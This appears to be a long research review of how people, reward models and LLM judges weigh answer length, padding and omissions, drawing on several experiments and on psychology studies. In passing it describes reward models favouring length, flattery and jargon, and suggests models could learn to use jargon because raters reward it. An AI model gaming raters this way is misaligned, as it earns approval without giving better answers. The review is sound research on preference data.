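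Four reward models preferred the longer version 60.1% of the time on average. Bharadwaj and colleagues call this figure the skew. If Δs is the longer version's score minus the shorter version's, then over N pairs

skew = (number of pairs with Δs > 0) / N.

They also measured miscalibration, which is the proportion of pairs where the model and the human majority chose different answers:

miscalibration = (number of pairs where the two choices differ) / N.

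The second measure can reveal errors that the first one misses. If people and a model each preferred the longer version in 34 of 100 pairs, their skews would be identical, but they would disagree on 68 pairs if those were 34 different pairs. A gap in skew does guarantee some disagreement. With people at 33.7% and the reward models at 60.1%, the models must have disagreed with the human majority in at least 26% of pairs. Bharadwaj and colleagues also tested lists, jargon, flattery and vagueness in the same way, and average miscalibration across the five features was 39.4%. They later retrained the reward models to reduce it.

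The figure of 33.7% makes the human preference for brevity look stronger than it was. On average, 71.9% of the votes on a pair agreed with the majority, so all three raters were unanimous on only about 14 of the 89 pairs. Random choices between the two versions would have been unanimous on about 22, though votes for a tie account for part of the shortfall. If agreement was similar whichever version won, the longer version received up to 43% of the individual votes. Deciding each pair by majority turned a modest preference among individuals into a two-to-one result. The 43% is also a fairer comparison with the 63% from Wu and Aji's crowd workers, who voted one at a time.

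### Removing content and adding padding

Paid online raters thus chose the longer version about 63% of the time when it was twice the length of a brief answer, but at most 43% of the time when it was a wordier rewrite. A simple explanation is that they want more information but dislike extra words. Such a rater would prefer the 40-word rice answer to both the 10-word and the 120-word ones. Lin and colleagues' students fit the same pattern, as they preferred a paragraph to a bare fact or a full article.

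Another possibility is that people prefer a certain length, whatever the content. Wu and Aji's answers were 50 or 100 words long, which is brief for a chatbot. Bharadwaj and colleagues asked GPT-4o for the most helpful answer it could give and set no word limit. A rater who wanted roughly 150 words might choose the longer version in Wu and Aji's experiment and the shorter version in Bharadwaj and colleagues'. Wu and Aji also asked for detail, while Bharadwaj and colleagues asked only which response people preferred. Separating these explanations would require an experiment that both shortens and pads the same answers, starting from several lengths.

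Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, applied both treatments to LLM judges instead of people. In 50 pairs, one answer was a padded version of the other, about 2.8 times as long, so an unbiased judge should have declared a tie. For these pairs, Soumik subtracted the share of verdicts for the shorter answer from the share for the longer one. In another 25 pairs, one answer was complete and the other was cut off.

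| LLM judge | Preference for the padded answer |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 |
| Llama 3.3-70B | +0.44 |

With 50 pairs, Claude's −0.12 is a difference of only six verdicts, too few to establish that it preferred concise answers. Llama's +0.44 is a difference of 22. All five judges chose the complete version over the cut-off one 88% to 100% of the time. GPT-4o and Claude favored longer answers that added information but showed no clear preference for padded ones, while Llama and Gemini Pro favored both. An experiment that only shortened answers would have mostly hidden these differences between the judges.

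The cuts in this test were mechanical, which probably made them easy to spot. An answer that stops partway is obviously incomplete, but the rice answer still reads well without its fridge limit. A judge could therefore score highly on truncated answers and still not notice a missing warning.

### When the raters know the subject

No published experiment appears to have given the same complete, shortened and padded answers to both subject experts and lay raters. The closest test with real experts is *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), in which practising lawyers, but no lay raters, compared legal documents.

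Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the documents for 30 tasks, such as a client email about a merger. Its instructions specified excellent, good or intermediate work on six qualities, including completeness and precision. The draft meant to be better was longer in 99.3% of pairs, and an excellent draft was typically twice as long as an intermediate one. The lawyers chose the draft meant to be better 66.9% of the time, so they did not simply pick the longer document every time. But the experiment could not separate the effect of quality from the effect of length on the choices they made in its favor.

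Yang and colleagues therefore brought back 12 of the lawyers to judge 300 pairs again with the lengths reversed. They kept the excellent draft and had the model write a new, longer version of the weaker one. If the excellent draft had w_E words and the weaker one w_B, the target for the new version was

2w_E − w_B.

For example, if the excellent draft had 1,500 words and the weaker one had 1,000, the new weaker draft would have 2,000, making it 500 words longer than the excellent draft instead of 500 words shorter. The lawyers chose the excellent draft in 70.3% of these pairs before the reversal and in 43.7% after it.

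To estimate how much of the original preference came from length, Yang and colleagues assumed that being longer had helped the excellent draft exactly as much as being shorter now hurt it. Let Q be the advantage from quality and L the advantage from length, in percentage points. Then

50 + Q + L = 70.3 and 50 + Q − L = 43.7,

so L is 13.3 and Q is 7.0. Length accounts for about two-thirds of the excellent draft's original advantage, and with drafts of equal length the lawyers would have chosen it about 57% of the time. The uncertainty is large. The 95% range for Q runs from 0.7 to 13.2 points.

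This result suggests that a preference for length is not limited to untrained raters. But the lawyers were not necessarily fooled. As Yang and colleagues acknowledge, some of the hundreds of extra words the model had to write may have contained useful analysis. Like Wu and Aji's experiment, this one changed content along with length, and a more thorough document may be better for lawyers.

Two details suggest that the lawyers relied partly on length as a shortcut. In the original pairs, they chose the longer, better draft about as often when the gap was under 337 words (64.0%) as when it was over 962 (65.7%). If they had been weighing the additional analysis, more of it should have made a bigger difference. The median comparison also took just under two minutes, even though half of the pairs differed by about 600 words or more. Yang and colleagues suggest that the lawyers may have saved some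 time by favouring the longer draft.

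## Length in large collections of ratings and in products people use

The experiments described so far used answers that researchers had prepared. In larger collections of ratings, people ask their own questions and judge whatever the models reply. This is closer to everyday use, but longer answers may differ from shorter ones in many ways besides length.

### Scores for answers to the same prompt

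PRISM is a public collection of ratings that crowd workers in 35 countries gave in late 2023. Each worker had about six short conversations with language models. At the start of each conversation, up to four models answered the same prompt, and the worker scored every answer from 1 to 100. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, reanalysed 29,347 of these scores, from 1,396 workers and 21 models, to find which features of an answer went with a high score.

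They compared each answer only with others in the same conversation. Some people score generously and some prompts are hard to answer well, so raw scores from different conversations are not comparable. If one participant gives two answers 90 and 70 and another gives two answers 40 and 20, both prefer the first by 20 points, and only the 20 points matter. In words, the regression is

score = conversation + features + model + position + remainder,

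and in symbols

s = α_c + Σ β_k x_k + μ_m + π_p + ε.

In this equation, s is the score of one answer, and α_c is a constant for the conversation that accounts for the difficulty of the prompt and how generously the participant scores. Each x_k is one of twelve features of the answer, such as its length or its relevance to the prompt, and β_k is the weight of that feature. The terms μ_m and π_p account for the model that wrote the answer and the answer's place on the screen, and ε is the unexplained remainder. Without μ_m, length would look more valuable than it is if a strong model happened to write long answers.

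Length had the largest weight of the twelve. An increase of one standard deviation in length, a typical difference between answers to the same prompt, went with 5.56 more points (95% range 4.9 to 6.2). The weight for relevance was 3.69, and refusals and disclaimers went with 2.14 fewer points. The effect of length was modest next to the typical gap of 52 points between the best and worst answers in a conversation. The whole formula explained only about a quarter of the variation in scores within conversations.

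After the first exchange, participants scored pairs of answers from a single model, and the weight of length fell from 5.56 to 1.84. Models vary in how well they handle a particular question, and the one that handles it better may also write more. Adjusting for each model's average score does not remove this effect. Two answers from the same model reflect more similar ability, so as much as two-thirds of the original weight may come from something other than length. The weight may also have fallen because two answers from one model tend to be similar in length, so a typical difference between them may amount to fewer words.

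Neither figure separates padding from content. The median answer in PRISM was only 57 words long, about the length of Wu and Aji's short versions, and a length cap cut off 12.9% of the answers mid-sentence. Participants were mostly choosing between short answers and somewhat longer ones, and Wu and Aji's raters also preferred the longer answers in that range. PRISM therefore offers little guidance on how people rate the answers of several hundred words that chatbots now often write.

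Chen and colleagues also found that length carried about one point more weight in conversations about values than in those on a freely chosen topic, and 1.68 points more in those about controversies. A longer answer has room for another side of a disputed question, which may be what participants were rewarding. PRISM's organisers asked participants to discuss their values or a controversial subject in 61% of the conversations, so the overall figure of 5.56 is probably somewhat high for everyday requests.

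### What the same people asked for

After each conversation, PRISM participants could write a comment, typically about 25 words long. Chen and colleagues searched these comments for phrases about length, such as "too long" or "more detail". The search detected requests for shorter answers from 7% of participants and requests for longer or more detailed answers from 24%. It also detected praise for brevity from 12% and praise for detail from 32%.

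Judged against an independent coder's reading of a sample of the comments, the search rules caught only about 22% of the requests for shorter answers and 18% of those for longer ones. About a quarter of the requests they flagged were false alarms, but they missed so many that the true shares are probably well above 7% and 24%. The rules missed both kinds about equally often, so requests for longer answers probably outnumber requests for shorter ones, although the estimates of what was missed are rough. Someone who asks for more detail or another example is also complaining about missing content, which is different from wanting more words.

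Participants who asked for shorter answers did reward length less. For each participant, Chen and colleagues took the share of other conversations with a request for shorter answers and subtracted the share with a request for longer ones. A rise from 0 to 1 on this measure lowered the weight of length by 6.16 points. By this estimate, a participant who asked for shorter answers once in five conversations, and never for longer ones, would have a weight of about

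5.56 − 6.16 / 5 ≈ 4.3,

and would still score longer answers higher. Even a participant who asked every time would end up at about −0.6, which is close to indifference. That last figure is an extrapolation, since few people can have complained so consistently.

The link also appeared when Chen and colleagues counted only requests from earlier conversations. It disappeared for requests in the same conversation, where one would expect it to be strongest. But a single conversation has at most four first-round scores, and a comment written at the end may refer to a later answer.

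Participants also differed in how much they rewarded length. After adjusting for how widely each person spreads their scores, the average weight on length was 0.23, with a standard deviation of 0.17 between people. If the weights follow a bell curve, about 9% of participants would tend to score shorter answers higher. A second, much less precise method could not confirm that these differences were stable.

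Participants' stated reasons for their choices showed little of this. They rated how much each of seven qualities, such as being factual or well written, had decided their choice, but length was not on the list. The importance they gave these qualities was almost unrelated to how much longer the chosen answer was (0.045, where 0 means no relation). Yet participants perceived longer answers as more factual and informative, so a rater who cites factual content may partly be responding to length. The same could be true of the explanations that Xu and colleagues counted.

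### Completeness and conciseness as separate weights

Word count lumps padding together with useful content. Jahan, Iqbal and Ray Choudhury (2026), in *LFQA-HP-1M*, gave answers separate scores for completeness and conciseness. They gathered 1.3 million choices between long answers from three sources: readers' votes on Reddit and on Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites; votes from Chatbot Arena; and the collection that Xu and colleagues had published. From these they drew a sample of 5,074 pairs, scored every answer on nine qualities, and fitted a formula that predicts which answer people preferred:

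P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−d)), where d = Σ w_k (A_k − B_k).

A_k and B_k are the two answers' scores on quality k, and w_k is the weight of that quality. The last column of the table applies the formula to two answers that differ by one point on a single quality. This assumes that the weights apply to the scores after Jahan and colleagues rescaled them, mostly to a range of 1 to 5.

| Quality | Weight | Chance of winning with a one-point lead |
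|---|---|---|
| Coherence | 0.59 | 64% |
| Completeness | 0.41 | 60% |
| Conciseness | 0.17 | 54% |
| Use of examples | 0.12 | 53% |
| Fluency | 0.09 | 52% |
| Factuality | 0.05 | 51% |
| Specificity | 0.04 | 51% |
| Grammar | −0.04 | 49% |
| Relevance | −0.31 | 42% |

Completeness and conciseness can both have positive weights because each weight describes the effect of one score when the others are equal. Of two equally concise answers, people tended to choose the more complete one, and of two equally complete answers, the more concise one. An answer that is one point less complete would have to be about 2.3 points more concise to have an even chance of being chosen. This figure is the ratio of the unrounded weights, which round to 0.41 for completeness and 0.17 for conciseness.

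That rate depends on how the scores work. The conciseness score uses lexical density, roughly the proportion of words that carry content, and a one-point difference in it may be more or less common than a one-point difference in completeness. The paper also gives no margins of error, and the negative weight for relevance is a reason not to read the other weights too closely. Jahan and colleagues suggest that wordy answers score well on relevance but put people off. The negative weight could also arise because the relevance score largely overlaps with coherence and completeness. When scores rise and fall together, a formula can easily give one too much weight and compensate with a negative weight on another. The full formula picked the preferred answer 68% of the time.

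About 70% of the sample consists of votes from Reddit and Stack Exchange rather than ratings. A rater compares two answers, but a reader who upvotes a reply may not have seen the other one, and may be rewarding a joke. Early replies also have longer to collect votes, although the dataset partly corrects for this by counting a reply as preferred when it came later and still scored higher. Brevity may be more useful in a discussion thread than in a chatbot's answer, because other replies can supply what a short one leaves out.

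Jahan and colleagues did not test whether conciseness matters more to non-experts, although these data would have allowed it. The sample includes 750 pairs from Xu and colleagues' collection, balanced between expert and non-expert judgements, but Jahan and colleagues fitted one formula to the whole sample. The weight of 0.17 is therefore an average over experts, crowd workers, Arena voters and forum readers. Separate weights would have been imprecise anyway, with about 375 pairs per group.

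Jahan and colleagues also had LLM judges choose between the answers. GPT-4o's choice differed from the human choice on 419 test pairs, and in 248 of them it picked the longer answer. In this collection, too, people seem to have favored longer answers less than GPT-4o did.

### Nearly equal lengths in training data

In one of the best-known sets of training data, the preferred answers are only slightly longer than the rejected ones. Oprea and Bâra (2026), in *Preference learning in shades of gray*, examined about 169,000 pairs that Anthropic released for training models to be helpful and harmless. The chosen texts averaged 956 characters and the rejected ones 940, with a mean difference of 2.87 words. These figures appear to include the earlier conversation, which is the same for both texts in a pair. The final answers are therefore probably shorter, but the difference between them is unaffected.

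The average difference in length may be small because raters preferred shorter answers in some conversations and longer ones in others. Many of the conversations involve requests for something harmful or unwise, for which a brief refusal may be the better reply, while a request for ordinary advice usually deserves a longer answer. Oprea and Bâra also found that their best reward model ranked 75% of pairs correctly when given the length of each answer as an extra input, compared with 72% without it. This suggests that length helped somewhat to predict raters' choices, even though the average difference was tiny.

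### A claim that users overwhelmingly prefer concise answers

Esposito (2025), in *AI Should Be More Human, Not More Complex*, reports that users of AI search engines "overwhelmingly prefer" concise answers with sources. Participants compared answers from five systems without knowing which system wrote each one. The paper lists the number of participants as "10,000 (est.)". Esposito founded Eyed Softwares, which makes the winning system, Otus Web.

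Esposito prints the answers to only one question, "What is ArXiv?", about a website where scientists post papers. The table combines the length of each answer with the overall preference for each system.

| System | Words | Sources cited | Preferred by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Otus Web | 113 | 4 | 47% |
| Claude 4 | 195 | 0 | 15% |
| Brave Leo | 237 | 0 | 21% |
| Perplexity | 243 | 10 | 13% |
| ChatGPT | 466 | 8 | 4% |

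The shortest answer did best and the longest did worst, but the five systems also differed in style, layout, sources and content. One answer from each system is not enough to tell which of these differences decided the result. The figures do not support the claim about sources either. Among the other four systems, the two that cited no sources together received 36% of preferences, and the two that cited the most received 17%. The shortest answer's 47% is a clear lead among five options, but more than half of the participants preferred a longer answer.

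Esposito also gives no margins of error and does not explain why the number of participants is an estimate. Esposito says the measure of mental effort each answer demanded runs from 1 to 10, but reports a score of 0.2 for the winning system.

The winning answer is short but not especially concise, since it lists the site's subject areas twice and describes the site as open-access twice. It also omits that papers on the site have not gone through peer review, which the other four answers all mention and which a student deciding whether to rely on a paper from the site would need to know. At most, the study supports the claim that many people preferred one company's short answers to four longer alternatives for questions that ask for a definition. It offers no evidence that they would accept a short answer to a harder question, or that they noticed what this one left out.

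### Complaints about answers that are too short or too long

When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, many users complained that its answers were too brief. Tom's Guide reported that a Reddit thread called "GPT-5 is horrible" had 4,600 upvotes and 1,700 comments. The opening post began by objecting to "short replies that are insufficient".

The same post, as quoted in Futurism's *Not Impressed*, also criticized the model's style, its lack of personality and the tighter limits on use, so we can't tell which complaints its upvoters shared. OpenAI had also withdrawn older models that many people were used to. On launch day, the software that chooses which version of GPT-5 answers each question broke down for several hours. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the fault had made GPT-5 seem "way dumber" (quoted in Willison, 2025). Some of the short replies that annoyed people may have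 been poor for that reason.

Some users suspected that OpenAI had shortened GPT-5's answers to cut costs, according to TechCentral.ie's *OpenAI tweaks GPT-5 to make it ‘warmer and less annoying’* (2025). Altman promised a warmer model and more control over its personality. OpenAI also raised usage limits and let paying customers return to GPT-4o. Users who were happier after these changes did not necessarily want longer answers.

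Nine months later, OpenAI presented shorter answers as an improvement. ForkLog (2026) reproduced a post that described GPT-5.5 Instant, ChatGPT's new default model, as more concise, "which we heard you wanted". The model used about 30% fewer words, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Unveils GPT-5.5 Instant as ChatGPT’s New Default Model*. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* list another update three weeks later, with "fewer overly long or bullet-heavy responses".

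OpenAI hears from far more people than post on Reddit, so its account of what users want deserves some weight. But shorter answers are also cheaper to produce, and the company did not publish the feedback behind its claim. OpenAI said the new answers were tighter "without losing substance". Whether an average cut of 30% would do harm could depend on the answer being shortened. The padded rice answer would go from 120 words to 84, which leaves plenty of room for all four points. The concise one would go from 40 words to 28, and a writer would then have to drop a safety point or squeeze all four into a terser, less readable sentence.

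Changing the length of answers can also change other things about them. In June 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to its o4-mini model within a week. The update was meant to improve the length of responses, but automated monitoring had detected an increase in content flags.

*Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* (2026) provides independent evidence that chatbots write too much in reply to simple requests. It tested them on prompts for which a short reply is enough. Many models added context, qualifications or restatements anyway, and newer or more capable models were not consistently briefer. The test measured excess words but not whether users minded them.

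By August 2026 some users were complaining that AI answers had become too long, and others that they had become too short. On 25 August, The AI Downside's *‘It Answers in Poetry Now’* (2026) collected Reddit posts by people who found that Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT had become wordier. Two days later, The AI Downside's *‘Gotten Lazy’* (2026) collected posts about shorter answers from Perplexity and Claude. Claude may have drawn both complaints because people were using different versions, asking different kinds of question, or simply had different tastes.

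### Why complaints are a selected sample

Few users post about the length of an answer, and those who do are unlikely to be typical. Suppose that of a million users, 200,000 find a chatbot's answers too long and 100,000 find them too short. If one in a thousand of the first group complains in public and one in a hundred of the second group does, there will be 200 complaints about long answers and 1,000 about short ones, even though twice as many users find the answers too long.

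People also tend to complain about changes. When a company changes the length of its model's answers, users who liked the old length have a reason to post, and those who prefer the new one mostly don't. The wave of complaints in August 2025 may therefore reveal more about which way ChatGPT had changed than about the length most users wanted.

Online complaints are then filtered further. Reddit's voting moves popular grievances to the top, journalists quote the most striking ones, and The AI Downside exists to document what is wrong with AI. Some of the posts may not be in the users' own words. *ChatGPT users hate GPT-5’s “overworked secretary” energy, miss their GPT-4o buddy*, a news article reposted by aggregoctt, says that AI seemed to have written many of the GPT-5 complaints in part or in full. In an interview that TechYes republished, a speaker for OpenAI said that average users "don't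 hang out on Reddit or Twitter".

Feedback collected within a product covers more people, but it also has gaps. *Feedback by Design* (2026), a study of what stops users from correcting chatbots, found that participants often gave very short or vague feedback, or gave up. One said they held back because they were still learning from the answer. Someone still learning would also have trouble noticing that something is missing, so complaints probably underrepresent answers that are short and incomplete in ways only an expert would spot.

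PRISM avoids part of this problem because its organisers invited every participant to comment, whether or not the answers had annoyed them. Participants asked for longer answers more often than for shorter ones, and this finding is therefore better evidence than Reddit threads, although the answers in PRISM were much shorter than today's.

### Letting users choose

Some companies let users set the length of answers. Adobe's AI assistant has a menu for the level of detail, with options including "Concise", "Descriptive" and "Explanatory", according to Adobe's *Customize AI responses*. ChatGPT has a base style called "efficient" for shorter, more direct answers, according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT gets tone controls*. The separate controls that OpenAI added in December 2025 cover warmth, enthusiasm, emoji, and headings and lists. OpenAI's help page *Characteristics in ChatGPT* gives an example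 of reducing warmth while keeping the answer's length and completeness the same.

These menus suggest the companies do not expect one length to suit everyone. Figures on how many people choose each setting, and for which kinds of question, would be more informative than complaints, but neither company appears to have published any. Such figures would still need careful interpretation, because someone who picks "efficient" may want fewer pleasantries rather than fewer facts, and someone who keeps the default may be content with it or may never have opened the menu.

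## Why missing information is hard to notice, and why length can look like quality

A non-expert might favour a short answer because nothing seems to be missing from it, or a long one because it looks thorough. Psychologists studied both tendencies long before chatbots, using spoken requests, persuasive messages, and descriptions of cameras and cars. None of their participants rated AI answers, so applying the findings to such ratings is an inference.

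### Features that nobody mentions

Omission neglect is the tendency to judge something from the information given, without allowing for what is missing. Sanbonmatsu, Kardes and Herr (1992), in *The role of prior knowledge and missing information in multiattribute evaluation*, had people read about either a few or many good features of a camera. People with little or moderate knowledge of cameras rated it about equally highly, and with equal confidence, whether they read about a few features or many. Experts were less likely to reach a strong verdict from a few features.

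A simple formula shows how this could affect the rating of an answer. Suppose a rater adds up the importance of the points an answer includes:

score = Σ w_i x_i

Here x_i is 1 if the answer includes point i and 0 if it doesn't, and w_i is the importance of that point, with the weights adding up to 1. A rater who knows that safe reheating of rice depends on four equally important points scores the ten-word answer 0.25, because it includes only one of them. If the rater knows only what the answer says, they may put all the weight on heating the rice until it is steaming hot and score the same answer 1.

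In *Overestimating the Importance of the Given Information in Multiattribute Consumer Judgment*, Sanbonmatsu, Kardes and colleagues (2003) tested whether people shift the weights in this way. In one experiment, 171 students read comments on four features of a bicycle and then listed the features that matter most in any bicycle. On average, they listed 2.25 of the four they had read about and 1.23 of four others shown to different students. The gap was widest among students who knew little about bicycles (2.31 against 1.00). Among the most knowledgeable students, the gap was small enough that it could be due to chance (2.22 against 1.78), but there were only 18 of them. The lists may also partly reflect memory, since features people have just read about come to mind easily.

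Another experiment measured the weights directly. After reading about three good features of a car, 98 business students divided 100% of importance among the features on a list. Some got a short list with only those three features and a category for everything else, while others got a long list that also named six more features. Students gave the three known features 80.8% of the weight on the short list and 34.7% on the long one. They then rated the car from −4 to +4, averaging 1.65 after the short list and 0.31 after the long one. They had all read equally brief descriptions, so the reminder of what was missing lowered the rating.

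In the experiment closest to pairwise comparison, 83 students read a description of Car A that gave its price and three good features. Some also read about Car B, which had a similar price and six other good features. Car A scored 1.29 on its own and 0.66 beside Car B. Students who saw both cars also stopped treating Car A's features as more important than the rest. Sanbonmatsu and colleagues concluded that the fuller description had reminded students of what they did not know about Car A, though they acknowledged that a better car might also raise the standard.

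If the same is true of AI answers, a rater who scores the ten-word rice answer alone will rarely notice that it leaves out the fridge limit, but one who also sees the 40-word answer may well notice. Pairwise comparison would then help somewhat against omission neglect, as long as one of the answers includes the missing point. In Xu and colleagues' pair about baldness, neither answer included it.

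### Saying enough and no more

The philosopher Paul Grice proposed in 1975 that people in conversation follow a maxim of quantity, saying as much as the listener needs and no more. If readers expect the same of written answers, they should dislike both omissions and padding. Grice considered the rule against saying more than needed open to dispute.

Engelhardt, Bailey and Ferreira (2006) tested both halves of the maxim in *Do speakers and listeners observe the Gricean Maxim of Quantity?* They showed 22 students photographs of objects before and after a move, such as an apple going from a towel into a box, and asked them to rate a spoken instruction for the move from 1 to 5. "Put the apple in the box" gives too little information if the picture contains two apples, and "Put the apple on the towel in the box" gives more than necessary if it contains only one. Instructions with too little information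 averaged 2.80, compared with 4.35 for those that specified the object. In a follow-up, instructions with too much information averaged 4.31 and concise ones 4.67, a difference that could be due to chance.

When ten other students gave the instructions themselves, they included unnecessary detail about the object 30% of the time, but almost never left out detail the listener needed.

Davies and Katsos (2013), in *Are speakers and listeners ‘only moderately Gricean’?*, suspected that the original method had hidden a dislike of surplus words. Its scale defined 3 as adequate and 5 as impossible to improve, which may have encouraged high marks for extra detail. Its photographs were also complicated enough to make extra detail seem useful. Davies and Katsos asked 24 students how natural each instruction sounded with similar photographs, then tested another 24 with simpler pictures in which one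 character asks another to pass an object. The table shows how many points an instruction lost compared with one that had the right amount of detail for the same kind of picture.

| Experiment | Lost for saying too little | Lost for saying too much |
|---|---|---|
| Engelhardt and colleagues | 1.55 | 0.36 |
| Davies and Katsos, similar photographs | 0.98 | 0.61 |
| Davies and Katsos, simpler pictures | 1.19 | 0.92 |

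With the simpler pictures, students also took about half a second longer to rate an instruction with a needless adjective than one without. Speakers included unnecessary detail only about 8% of the time. In a reply, *Are listeners ‘fully’ Gricean?*, the original team objected that Davies and Katsos had overstated its position. The ratings themselves are fairly consistent. Listeners dislike getting too little information more than getting too much, and their tolerance for extra detail depends on whether it could be useful.

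By analogy, raters should prefer a complete answer to an incomplete one and, less strongly, a concise answer to a padded one. But the listeners in these experiments could see how many apples there were, whereas someone who has never heard of *Bacillus cereus* cannot tell what an answer about rice needs to include. To this person, the 10-word answer may seem sufficient and the fridge limit unnecessary. The same dislike of unnecessary detail could therefore lead an expert to choose the 40-word answer and a non-expert to choose the 10-word one.

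Grice's theory also allows for the opposite reaction. A reader who trusts the writer to say only what matters may conclude that the fridge limit matters because the writer mentioned it. Sanbonmatsu and colleagues considered this explanation for their results but doubted that it fully explained them, because knowledgeable participants should have trusted the writer too. That objection is not decisive, because people who know bicycles have less need to infer what matters from someone else's description.

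A person may also need more than a literal answer to their question. Tsvilodub, Franke and colleagues (2023), in *Overinformative Question Answering by Humans and Machines*, asked people to reply to requests for things that were unavailable. For example, a customer asks for iced tea in a café that has only iced coffee, soda and Chardonnay. The most common reply offered just the best substitute, here the iced coffee. In a second experiment, the researchers kept the options the same but changed the customer's reason for asking, and people changed their suggestions to match. In that experiment, 8% of replies offered no alternative or other help, and 3% listed everything available.

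The now-obsolete GPT-3 listed everything in 42% of its replies, but in none after the researchers showed it one example of a good reply. Tsvilodub and colleagues did not test which replies customers preferred, and people may have kept their lists short partly to save typing. But if readers want the kind of replies these people gave, they will welcome extra information that serves their purpose and see the rest as padding. Paid contractors often have to guess the asker's purpose, so they may mistake useful extras for padding.

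### The number of arguments as a shortcut

Research on persuasion may explain why people might favour longer answers. Petty, Cacioppo and Goldman (1981) found that people responded mainly to the quality of the arguments when an issue was personally relevant to them, and mainly to the speaker's expertise when it wasn't. People could use length as a similar shortcut for judging an answer. Strong cases often take longer to make, so people may learn to assume that a longer message makes a stronger case.

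Wood, Kallgren and Preisler (1985), in *Access to Attitude-Relevant Information in Memory as a Determinant of Persuasion*, cite a 1984 experiment by Petty and Cacioppo in which readers who seemed to rely on shortcuts agreed more with nine arguments than with three. Those readers might have agreed more because nine arguments contain more information, so Wood and colleagues varied the wording and kept the number of arguments at three.

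They asked 120 students to list facts about environmental preservation and things they had done about it, and measured their knowledge by the length of these lists. One to two weeks later, each student read an interview with someone who argued against preservation. The arguments were either strong or weak, and came in a long version of about 160 words or a short one of 71 to 83. The long version was wordier and more detailed but made essentially the same points. The table shows how far students' opinions moved towards the speaker's position on a 15-point scale, calculated from the published averages.

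| Students' knowledge | Effect of longer wording | Effect of stronger arguments |
|---|---|---|
| Low | +1.5 | −0.8 |
| Medium | +0.2 | +0.8 |
| High | +0.1 | +1.1 |

As the shortcut theory predicts, longer wording persuaded the students who knew least, and stronger arguments persuaded those who knew most. But the evidence is weaker than the table makes it look. Although length had a significant effect among the low-knowledge students, the difference between the three groups in how they responded to length could be due to chance, and so could the −0.8.

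Another problem with extending this result to raters is that length made no significant difference to how convincing and well thought out students found the message, even in the low-knowledge group. Students in that group could also clearly tell strong arguments from weak ones, scoring them about 10.5 and 6.4 out of 15. Longer wording changed their opinions but not their assessment of the arguments, and a rater's task is closer to giving an assessment. Students did consider the speaker somewhat more expert when the message was long, but in the published averages this effect appears mostly among those who knew most. If length were a shortcut for the uninformed, the effect would appear mostly among those who knew least.

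Other experiments are inconclusive. Chaiken (1980), in *Heuristic Versus Systematic Information Processing*, found that six arguments were more persuasive than two for people who expected to discuss the topic later. These people had good reason to read closely, so they may have responded to the content of the extra arguments. *Relationship between Involvement in an Issue and Number of Arguments* reports another comparison of nine arguments with three. The researchers made some students care about the issue by letting them vote on their own exam questions. The number of arguments had no significant effect overall.

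### Jargon that seems to fill a gap

An explanation can also look complete because it contains technical terms. In *How laypeople evaluate scientific explanations containing jargon*, Cruz and Lombrozo ran nine experiments with 6,698 participants to find out when jargon makes an explanation more satisfying. One question was why some candy gives off light when crushed. The circular explanation was only that crushing the candy can result in visible light. In the jargon version, "charged leptons collide" and release electromagnetic waves. The researchers also wrote minimal explanations, which gave part of the mechanism, and complete ones, which gave every step.

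In the first three experiments, participants rated explanations from 1 to 7, and each experiment used one level of completeness. The table gives the average satisfaction with the plain version and how much adding jargon changed it.

| Explanation | Satisfaction with plain version | Change in satisfaction | Change in ease of understanding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circular | 2.81 | +0.68 | −0.10 |
| Minimal | 3.91 | −0.02 | −0.60 |
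| Complete | 4.40 | −0.08 | −0.55 |

Jargon made only the circular explanation more satisfying, and it made the other two harder to understand. The remaining three changes could be due to chance. Participants told Cruz and Lombrozo that they saw fewer gaps in a circular explanation when it contained jargon, and seeing fewer gaps accounted for some or all of the added satisfaction. Invented terms such as "dryholysis" had a similar effect, so participants could not have been learning from the terms. They seem to have assumed that the words they did not understand supplied the missing part.

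The illusion weakened when participants had to write their own explanations. Their satisfaction with the circular explanations that contained jargon then fell by 0.42 points, while satisfaction with the plain ones rose slightly.

Across these experiments, participants rated complete explanations about 1.6 points higher than circular ones, even though nobody saw both kinds in the same experiment. Laypeople can therefore notice some gaps without help. However, any careful reader can see that a circular explanation repeats the question, whereas nothing in the ten-word rice answer suggests that a fridge limit is missing. The complete explanations were also about three times as long, so length may have contributed to their higher ratings.

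Length alone cannot explain the ratings, though. Replacing plain words with jargon in a circular explanation raised satisfaction by 0.40, even though the word count stayed about the same. Adding jargon to complete explanations lengthened them from about 40 words to nearly 60 but did not make them more satisfying. If people simply equated length with quality, they would have rated the longer versions higher, unless the harder wording cancelled out the benefit.

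Cruz and Lombrozo suggest that language models could learn to use jargon because people respond well to it, but they did not test this. Their results imply that technical terms might help an incomplete answer more than a complete one. For example, the answer "Yes, if you denature the enterotoxins" is dangerously wrong and also incomplete, but a rater might overlook its omissions more easily than if it were written in plain English.

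### Where the explanations disagree

The table shows what each account predicts for a non-expert who sees two plainly worded answers side by side. The maxim of quantity appears twice because its prediction depends on whether the rater considers the missing point necessary. All the predictions are inferences from experiments on other kinds of judgement.

| Account | Complete or shorter and incomplete | Padded or concise | Complete or incomplete but padded to the same length |
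|---|---|---|---|
| Omission neglect | Complete | No preference | Complete |
| Quantity, if the point seems necessary | Complete | Concise | Complete |
| Quantity, if the point seems unnecessary | Incomplete | Concise | No preference |
| Length as a sign of quality | Complete | Padded | No preference |

Three of the four rows predict that the complete answer will beat the shorter, incomplete one, so the preference of Wu and Aji's crowd workers for 100-word answers cannot show which account is right. Padded answers are a better test. The raters in Bharadwaj and colleagues' study leaned towards the less wordy version, which fits the maxim of quantity better than the use of length as a sign of quality. Raters may differ, however, and a tired one may rely on length more than a fresh one.

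No experiment described so far gave lay raters the comparison in the last column. The rice answer shows how such an experiment could work. Removing the warning against a second reheating cuts the concise answer from 40 words to 33, and adding "I hope this helps you with dinner!" brings it back to 40. If raters still preferred the complete answer, length could not be the reason. Seven words are too few to make much difference, so a real test would need longer answers, as well as many questions.

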